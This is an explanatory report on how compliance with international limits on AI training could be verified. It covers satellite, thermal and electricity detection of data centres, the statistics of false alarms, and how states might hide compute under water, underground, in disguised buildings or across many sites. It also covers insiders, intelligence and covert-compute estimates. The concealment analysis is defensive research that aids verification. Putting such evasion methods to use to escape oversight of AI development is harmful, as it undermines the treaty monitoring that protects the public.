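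How much an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on its resolution. Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose images are free, has pixels about 10 metres wide, which is enough to see that someone has cleared a field and put up a large building. The fans on a cooling unit are often only about a metre across. At 30 centimetres per pixel, each fan is about three pixels wide, so analysts can count the fans and estimate how much heat the unit removes.

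Companies sell images this sharp. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, several can photograph the ground at a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, and others cover the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. Radar satellites can also capture images at night and through cloud.

| What the site shows | Sensor | Resolution | Cooperation needed from the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
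| Cleared land and new buildings | Sentinel-2 | About 10 m | None |
| Cooling units and their fans | Commercial satellites | 30 cm or finer to count fans | None |
| Generators, substations and power lines | Commercial satellites | Roughly 50 cm | None |
| The same equipment, seen from the side | Drones and aircraft | Centimetres | Access to its airspace |
| Waste heat | Thermal satellites | 3.5 m | None |
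| Waste heat from single cooling units | Thermal cameras on drones | Finer than from orbit | Access to its airspace |
| Steady electricity load | Utility meters | One reading per customer | Access to utility records |

The last column matters most between rival governments. *National technical means* is the arms-control term for methods that need little or no access from the suspected country, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies it to AI. The classic example is satellites. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how images from Planet, a company with more than 200 satellites, exposed new missile silos in China. A data centre is harder to recognise in such images than a field of missile silos, because it looks rather like a warehouse.

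Thermal cameras can show whether the equipment is running. In January 2026 the company SatVu released a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with heat visible at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The mine's heat looks much like that of an AI data centre, so a thermal image can confirm that a building uses a lot of power but not what it uses the power for.

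Thermal images can also show that a data centre is not yet running. The monitoring company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a new 50 MW data-centre unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment was already on the roof, but all of it was cold, and SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the unit was not yet running. Ordinary satellite photographs sometimes also show whether a building is operating. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts used such smears to judge that a building in Virginia was operating.

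A data centre's electricity load is unusually steady. An office uses most of its power during the day, while a data centre may draw nearly as much at three in the morning as at noon. A utility could search its meter readings for large, flat loads. This is useful to a government looking for undeclared private data centres on its own territory, but much less useful for catching the government itself, which could withhold or falsify the records.

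Other signals are harder to collect from a distance. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays on cables inside the building. Sensors can detect the vibration of fans and compressors only from nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to find new sites.

### How the signs fade with size

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 100 MW, and its cooling alone is conspicuous. The Virginia site is close to this size, with an estimated 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site this large would be difficult, though they don't rule it out.

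A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit on about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, so the building itself no longer stands out, but its cooling equipment does. At around 10 MW, owners typically use large water-cooled systems with cooling towers, in which fans blow air through falling water and some of the water evaporates, carrying off heat. This equipment only makes economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is suspicious.

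An analyst who knows where to look can still easily examine a site not much larger than this. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* covers a New York site that had an estimated 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 MW. Its owner was adding a fourth building, and analysts could count 17 cooling units on that building's roof before its shell was complete.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes that work like large air conditioners, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have them too. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning. About 43% of American commercial buildings have units of this kind.

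Electricity load also becomes less distinctive as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Pilz and Heim considered this an undercount, partly because they lacked data on Chinese sites, and the industry has grown since. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw large, steady loads, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Even so, a country's list of customers above 10 MW might be short enough to check one by one. The United States alone has millions of customers with loads around 100 kW, which is what a single container draws.

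The last column of this table applies the earlier conversion from chips to FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Similar to | Training run possible in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Other very large data centres | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | Few buildings of that size | 10²⁵ FLOP |
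| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Much of the commercial building stock | 10²³ FLOP |

How useful satellites are therefore depends on the limit an agreement sets. The two most permissive proposals limit training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about eight years on 10,000 H100-equivalents. A satellite search that reliably found every site larger than that would do much to enforce this limit. It would do less to enforce the strictest proposal's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site that looks like a hospital from above could reach it in a month.

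Training would also be hard to detect by satellite if a cheat spread it over many small sites, as MIRI fears. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips, the size Scher and Thiergart use as an example, would hold 100,000 chips, but each site would draw only about 5 MW. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

New chips make undeclared computation harder to find because each generation does more computation per megawatt. Agreements limit computation, but the equipment that satellites detect grows with a site's power use. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW. If satellites still missed sites below 10 MW, the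 compute that could go undetected in one building would have more than doubled.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites can detect data centres down to 10 MW comes from one piece of work. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller sites. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

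Four sites are too few to show how well the method works on small data centres. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

The result for large sites is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many the sample contained, which images Clymer used or how the program reached its decisions. If the program found all of 100 large sites, it probably misses very few, but a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still find all of ten about one time in eighteen.

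More importantly, the published result does not include a false-positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly labelled as data centres. A program that labelled every building a data centre would also find every site above 10 MW. Without that rate, nobody can tell from the result how many buildings inspectors would have to visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit comes from a single analysis, that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. But the limit could also be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. That many chips would probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch's analysts can recognise these buildings because they know what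 Amazon's other sites look like, but that would not help them with an unfamiliar design. They expect buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as owners pack more power into the same space.

### False alarms and a second signal

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when very few of the buildings searched are hidden data centres. Suppose a country has one million buildings large enough to check, and ten of them are hidden data centres. A program analyses satellite images of all one million, wrongly flagging 1% of the ordinary buildings and correctly flagging 90% of the data centres. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms and nine real finds, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged buildings would be a data centre.

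A hundred teams, each visiting one building a day, would need 100 days to visit all 10,000 buildings on the list. Few governments would agree to that many surprise visits by foreign inspectors, mostly to hospitals and factories. Verifiers would therefore want to shorten the list before asking to enter any building.

They can do this with a second signal, such as electricity use. Suppose this check also flags 1% of ordinary buildings and 90% of data centres, and that its errors have nothing to do with those of the image search. Only buildings that fail both checks stay on the list, so the false-positive rates multiply:

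remaining false alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100

| Stage | Ordinary buildings on the list | Hidden data centres on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| After satellite images | 10,000 | 9 |
| After an independent second check | 100 | 8 |
| After an independent third check | 1 | 7 |

After two checks, about one in thirteen of the buildings remaining on the list is a data centre, and the hundred teams could finish in a little over a day. But each extra check may discard a real site. Verifiers could lose fewer real sites by keeping any building that at least two of three checks flag, though this would also leave more false alarms on the list.

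The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent because a data centre that looks ordinary from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power. That is a good reason to use both, but an ordinary building can look suspicious in both for the same reason. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has large cooling units on its roof, gives off heat all night and draws a steady load. If one in five of the ordinary buildings flagged in the images also had a suspicious electricity load, the second check would leave 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

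Evidence about purchases would separate such cases better, since the owner of a refrigerated warehouse has no reason to import AI servers. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that borrows from anti-money-laundering methods, suggests combining satellite images with records of hardware orders, server imports, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. Much of this information is public in some countries, but elsewhere verifiers would have to rely more on intelligence and human sources.

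### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI already combines sources this way, though mostly for sites whose owners are not hiding them. Its analysts usually start from news, company announcements, commercial databases or social media. They then look for the site in satellite images and compare what they see with permits and company documents.

One search began when the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts went through images of Madison County and found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre the analysts had already identified in Indiana, so they added the site to the catalogue.

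Permits often provide details that images can't. In the United States, a company needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit may list how many there are and how much power each can supply. These figures used to be a good guide to the size of the whole site, but they are becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI data centres have much less backup power than they use at their peak.

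To estimate a site's computing capacity from an image, the analysts start with the cooling. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gives the capacity of a unit from features such as the number and width of its fans. The next step is a short formula:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts then work out the number of chips from the power and the likely type of chip.

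Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the cooling water flow in a permit. Most estimates are less accurate than this. Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

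Larger errors happen when an analyst mistakes one type of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. Analysts can use the other sources to check for such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's analysts had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

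The catalogue has grown quickly since its launch in November 2025, when it held 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The 15% figure in the July 2026 analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten dates from that launch. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are still in the United States, but coverage now extends to China, where Epoch AI has examined Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

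The remaining 54% may be missing from the catalogue without being hidden, because the catalogue mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and its analysts give priority to the largest sites. They warn that many data centres below 100 MW may be missing and could together hold significant compute. That threshold is ten times the size at which satellite detection supposedly becomes unreliable. The gap arises partly because the analysts look for sites in the news, which covers smaller ones less, and they are now using satellite images more to fill it.

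The 46% figure also doesn't measure how many undeclared sites a verifier would find, because Epoch's analysts usually know the company and the approximate location before they open an image. They have occasionally found sites by accident. For example, they found an Amazon and a Microsoft data centre in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's, but that was in a business park where they already expected data centres. A fairer test would give searchers images of a whole region without news reports or permits, then count how many known data centres they found and how many ordinary buildings they flagged.

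## Data centres built to stay hidden, and the clues that remain

Satellites find large data centres partly because most owners don't try to hide them. An owner who meant to break an agreement could pick a less visible place, disguise the building or divide the chips among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they say deliberate concealment needs more investigation. One detailed study has now examined the seabed as a hiding place.

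### Under water

An underwater data centre is a group of sealed steel capsules on the seabed. A cable from the shore carries electricity and data. The surrounding water cools the capsules, so the site needs none of the cooling towers or chillers that analysts look for on land.

Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. They drew 240 kW and included no GPUs. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan, and its newer, partly submerged site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

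*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could go much further and train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s under water. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW, and servers and network switches would raise the total to about 150 MW. Denser recent chips could bring it to 200 MW. This is a cautious estimate, since Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 1 MW per 1,000 chips would give only 100 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

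Such a project could get its power through submarine cables, which already carry gigawatts, and cold water would make cooling easier. The main obstacle is maintenance. Natick's servers failed at about one eighth the rate of similar servers on land, probably because dry nitrogen filled the capsule and no technicians were there to knock cables loose. But a server that did fail stayed broken until Microsoft raised the capsule after two years.

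Ordinary servers can tolerate this because other servers take over the work. A training run is more fragile, since thousands of chips have to work in step and one bad connection can interrupt all of them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can often restart the job on spare machines, but the faulty part stays out of use until someone reaches it.

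The optical connections between chips are especially troublesome because technicians fix them by hand, by unplugging a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre. A nitrogen atmosphere prevents corrosion but not these faults. A state could install many spare connections and chips instead, but Teague and colleagues think this would take so much money and time that only a state whose main aim was concealment would attempt it. A reliable way of repairing capsules under water would weaken their argument considerably.

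### Heat, sound and ships

If a state did build such a cluster, thermal satellites would probably not see it. The water above it would warm by roughly

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

In a calm lake, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. A satellite might detect that rise. In most open coastal water, however, the current spreads the heat so widely that the rise is smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. The satellites that measure sea temperature accurately also have coarse pixels. The newest satellite from SatVu, the company that photographed the Texan bitcoin mine, has much finer pixels, but its sensor lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to correct for moisture in the air.

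Sound travels further. The transformers in the capsules would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the combined sound at 127 to 147 decibels one metre away, and a listening device would need about 75 decibels to pick it out from the background. In shallow water the sound weakens by about 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres):

- At 127 decibels it can lose 52 decibels, which happens over about 3 km.
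- At 147 decibels it can lose 72 decibels, which happens over about 60 km.

The formula overestimates how well sound carries over long distances, because the seabed absorbs some of it, so the study uses a working range of 5 to 20 km. A country's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast, so the listening devices would usually have to be inside it, and a state with something to hide would watch for them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would not identify a data centre. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could survey the suspected area, but an agreement would have to allow this explicitly, and a state that refused any such clause would give others reason to wonder why.

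These acoustic figures are rough. The sound estimate could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, which changes the distance tenfold by the same formula. Nobody has built a cluster of this kind to test the estimate against.

Teague and colleagues think a hidden data centre is most likely to be discovered during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, and building the capsules takes similar skills, so the study assumes 20 to 30 suitable shipyards worldwide. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transmitter. Analysts already use this technique to detect illegal fishing and sanctions evasion. Ship tracking would miss a cable laid before the agreement began, or one that looked like part of a commercial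 project. But training requires repairs, which would keep bringing ships back to the same place.

### Underground and disguised sites

Data centres on land largely avoid the maintenance problem. Technicians can reach broken machines on foot in an underground data centre, whether it is in a mine or an excavated cavity. They can do the same in a building disguised as an ordinary factory, where they can also arrive for work without attracting attention and the chips can come in ordinary deliveries. Teague and colleagues therefore think both options would be easier for a cheat than the seabed, and that the disguised building would be the easiest.

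| Site | Maintenance | Chance of discovery during construction | Chance of discovery once running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under water | Very difficult | Highest | Lowest, apart from repair visits |
| Underground | Much easier | Lower, since it can resemble mining or civil works | Probably higher than under water |
| Disguised industrial building | Easiest | Lowest | Probably higher than under water |

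The comparison is a judgement in the study's conclusion, without calculations like those for the seabed. Any 100 MW site, even one inside a mountain, still has to take in that power as electricity and release it as heat. The owner of a data centre disguised as a factory must also explain why it uses so much power and ships so few products. An investigator can check these clues at a site already under suspicion, but they are much less help in deciding which of a country's factories to suspect.

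### Training spread over many sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that cheats could also avoid large sites by spreading their training over many small ones. Slow communication between sites makes this difficult. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples, and after every step they combine their results before starting the next. This takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre but can take minutes between distant sites. Researchers have therefore developed methods in which each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it alone for many steps, and only then averages its changes with those of the other sites.

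A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a line with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If one training step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait during each exchange, the result depends on how often the sites exchange their changes:

| Steps between exchanges | Time calculating | Time exchanging | Share of time the chips are working |
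|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 6% |
| 100 | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 86% |
| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 97% |

When exchanges between sites are rare, the copies of the model diverge, so their average is a little worse than a model trained in one place with the same number of FLOP. This gap tends to grow with the number of sites. Each site also needs enough chips to hold the whole model, which sets a minimum size for a site.

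Companies have openly trained models this way. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s on three continents, and reported that the chips were busy 83% of the time. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, reported training it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and called the run the largest of its kind so far.

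A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token. By that rule, INTELLECT-1, which was trained on a trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³. The Covenant-72B figure is half of the strictest proposal's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so dispersed training is already a problem for an agreement that strict. But it is only about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither run shows how well dispersed training works at that scale.

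Spreading the chips out makes each site harder to recognise but gives investigators more sites to find. If 20 sites each have a 10% chance of discovery, and these chances are independent, the chance that investigators find at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same organisation would probably use the same design and precautions everywhere. This lowers the chance that investigators find any site at all. But once they find one, they know what the others look like and can follow its suppliers and data connections to them.

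### What insiders know

Some of the people who build and run a secret data centre have to know what it is, even if it is disguised from outsiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, so states could have them ready sooner than most devices that monitor chips. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

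The chance that an insider reports a hidden site depends heavily on how loyal the staff are. If 200 people know about a site and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and have them watched, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth for a well-run state project. Smaller sites also need fewer people, which reduces the chance further.

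What an insider can reveal depends on their job. An electrician may know the address and the power supply but not what the chips are for. A researcher may know which model the project is training but not where the chips are. A purchasing manager may know how many chips the project has and who supplied them. Two partial reports can be more useful together than either is alone, provided they come from different people.

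Reporting a company to one's own government can be risky, and reporting that government to a foreign one might count as treason. Insiders would therefore need a secret way to contact the inspectors, and a safe country where they and their families could go if they were discovered. The agreement could also require every member to legalise such reports, although a state that cheats on the main obligation might well ignore this one. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the reporting private and narrow in scope, so that staff can tell the verifiers about a violation without making state or company secrets public.

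A reward would help persuade insiders who have no moral objection to the project to report it. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, but a secret state project might never pay a penalty, so the other parties would have to fund the reward. They could afford a large one. The chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so a $100 million reward would be about 3% of that. Large rewards also attract false reports, so investigators would want checkable details before paying, such as serial numbers or a building's layout.

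Inspectors can question employees separately about their work and compare the answers, without relying on anyone to come forward. A false story is harder to maintain when many people have to tell it. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection could make interviews more powerful, but warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews are less useful if the host government chooses whom inspectors can question.

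### Researchers who disappear from view

Frontier AI depends on a fairly small group of specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that the people critical to progress number only in the hundreds. Several proposals therefore include monitoring where such researchers work. If a dozen experts in large-scale training left their jobs within a few months for employers with no visible business, investigators would have reason to look further.

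In a well-known precedent, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. He was right, although he could not tell from the silence where the work was going on or how far it had advanced.

The same clue would be weaker today, because AI companies already keep much of their research private and people often change jobs without announcing it. A government could also let its researchers keep their public positions and work on the secret project part-time. As AI systems take over more of the research, as Amodei says they are doing, a covert project will need fewer specialists whose absence could be noticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out 28 ways of checking limits on research, and treats the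 search for covert projects as a separate group. It ranks these methods by informally weighing their costs and benefits, because there have been no trials to measure them.

### Purchases, payments and intercepted messages

Even a project that employs few people has to buy servers, network switches, transformers and cooling equipment for a large cluster, and each purchase leaves records with a supplier, a bank and perhaps a customs office. These records can show that a company has bought far more equipment than its known business requires, and they may also include a delivery address.

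Research on chip smuggling suggests how much such records can reveal. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The evidence showed large-scale smuggling and identified some of the companies involved. But the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and much of the evidence became public long after the chips were moved.

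Financial records are most useful for finding hidden data centres when the banks and suppliers are under a government that wants to enforce the agreement. A state running its own secret project can pay through its own banks and buy from its own manufacturers. Its purchases of foreign parts would then be the easiest to detect, which is another reason to track the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory.

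Intelligence agencies can look for the same facts without permission. Intercepted communications (signals intelligence) might reveal an official discussing deliveries, or regular large data transfers between sites with no obvious connection. Agencies can also hack computer systems or recruit employees as spies. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how large a site must be for signals intelligence to find it, because concealment can suppress the signals and agencies do not publish their capabilities.

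Intelligence is also hard to use in a dispute. If the United States accused China of running a secret data centre, other countries would ask for proof, and providing it might expose the spy or wiretap it came from. Baker and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of intelligence, since third parties cannot easily check what one country has gathered alone.

### How Iran's secret enrichment plants came to light

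Iran's nuclear programme shows how these clues work in practice. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that the government was building a secret nuclear facility near Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction. Enrichment plants concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use.

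A second plant, at Fordow, was harder to find because it was inside a mountain near Qom. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about it in a brief letter. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known of the site and accused Iran of concealing it. American officials said their intelligence agencies had followed the site for several years, and that Iran had sent the letter because it had learned the site had been discovered.

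Iran said construction had begun in 2007. The agency replied that commercial satellite images showed work at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images existed long before the announcement, but a tunnel in a mountain can have many uses. American officials said they had waited until construction was far enough along to leave little doubt about the site's purpose.

| Event at Fordow | Date |
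|---|---|
| First construction visible in satellite images | 2002–2004 |
| Construction resumes | 2006 |
| Iran informs the agency, and three governments announce the discovery | September 2009 |
| Inspectors visit | October 2009 |
| Enrichment begins | Late 2011 |

The public learned of the plant about three years after construction resumed, but about two years before it enriched any uranium, so by that standard detection succeeded. The same delay would be much more damaging with AI. A hundred thousand H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a hidden cluster found three years after construction began might have finished its training long before. And while a centrifuge plant stays in one place, copies of the resulting model could be anywhere by then.

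The record also includes only the secret plants that someone found, so cases like these two cannot show what share of secret sites investigators discover.

### Combining clues

At Fordow, neither the images nor the other intelligence settled the question at first. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how much confidence several uncertain clues can justify together. It is simplest to use with odds:

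new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a clue is the probability of seeing it if the site is a hidden data centre, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site is something else. Suppose analysts begin with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) that a factory is a hidden data centre, and then find three independent clues.

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
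|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The owner has bought network switches it does not seem to need | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| An informant says the factory contains AI chips | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| The building gives off steady heat at night | 2 | 24 to 9 | 73% |

None of the three clues is strong. Even the informant's report would be only four times as likely if the factory were a data centre as if it were not. Together, they raise the probability that it is a data centre from 10% to about 73%, which is a good reason to ask for an inspection, though not proof.

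The multiplication is valid only if each clue adds something new. Suppose the informant works for the company that sold the switches, and has merely guessed what they are for. The analysts would then be counting the purchase twice. The correct ratio for the second clue is the one that applies once they already know the first:

| Ratio for the informant's report, given the purchase | Final odds | Final probability |
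|---|---|---|
| 4 (fully independent) | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| 2 (partly based on the purchase) | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| 1 (entirely based on the purchase) | 6 to 9 | 40% |

Correlated clues are a particular danger when intelligence agencies share information, because three reports that seem independent may all come from one source. A cheat could also plant false clues at an innocent site to waste inspectors' time.

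The starting odds matter just as much. If ten buildings in a million are hidden data centres, the same three clues would raise the probability that a randomly chosen building is one of them to only about 0.02%.

Evidence can also lower the probability. Suppose an inspection would expose a real data centre nine times out of ten, and inspectors visit the factory and find nothing. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is 0.1, so the probability drops from 73% to 21%. Owners of innocent sites would therefore have a reason to let inspectors in.

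In practice, analysts would have to estimate all these numbers, and they might disagree. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) faces the same difficulty in its model of how new technology affects the detection of secret nuclear programmes. The odds of detection depend on whether the technology for hiding a programme or for finding it is ahead, and the model assumes they are 50% when the two are level. Such models are more useful for studying how the odds change than for estimating the odds themselves.

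### Models of covert AI projects

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI's future, has produced the most developed public estimate of how much compute a cheat could hide. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". Timewell, a Japanese website, notes that Plan A is mainly a recommendation rather than a prediction, and that its authors were still correcting it in late September.

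In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the rest should appear in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. Under these assumptions, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

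Plan A's estimate of 98.5% is well above the share anyone has traced so far. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's capacity to particular companies, and a smaller share to particular sites. Governments could do much better with access to sales records. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China alone make up 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to remain untraced. The two governments could reach 98.5% only if China declared most of those smuggled chips.

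A researcher at MIRI gives a wider range, guessing that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that nobody really knows. The table compares these figures with Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound. The last column assumes that the cheat gathers all the chips in one place and uses 40% of their peak speed.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
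|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher's guess, lower end | 10,000 | 290 days |
| 1.5% of the 20.2 million in 2026 | 300,000 | 10 days |
| MIRI researcher's guess, upper end | 500,000 | 6 days |
| Plan A's covert project, 2029 | 500,000 | 6 days |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's upper bound | 1,000,000 | 3 days |

The estimates vary widely, but even the lowest would let a violator reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the most permissive limit in any of the proposals, in about two months.

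The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects a covert project to make slow progress. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 would have only 0.5% as much compute as the legal effort. This is reassuring if the main danger is that a cheat overtakes everyone else, but less so if any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, because a small share of so much compute may be enough to build one. Scher and colleagues take the second view and therefore propose much stricter limits.

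Better algorithms could narrow the gap by letting a covert project get more out of the same chips. Plan A proposes that AI companies be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work, but a covert project could read the same publications. Plan A therefore proposes that legal projects limit new algorithms and advance mainly by adding chips, because ideas spread to covert projects much more easily than hardware does. The drawback is that more chips would be available for a race if the agreement broke down.

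A hidden stock of chips would shrink slowly as chips failed. At the failure rate that operators saw at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, about 0.45% a year, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year. If new chips no longer leaked out of the supply chain, the cluster would fall further behind legal data centres every year, but it could still train a model of the size its owner originally planned.

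## Monitoring what a declared data centre is running

A declared data centre's location and chips are known, but its owner could still use the chips for a forbidden training run. The crudest way to prevent this is to switch the chips off and make sure they stay off.

### Switching off what nobody can check

Inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and disconnect the racks. They would then install cameras in the halls and fit the power connectors with seals that break visibly if anyone reconnects the racks. A meter on the main supply would add an easy check, since a site draws very little power when its racks are off. The inspectors would not need access to models or customer data.

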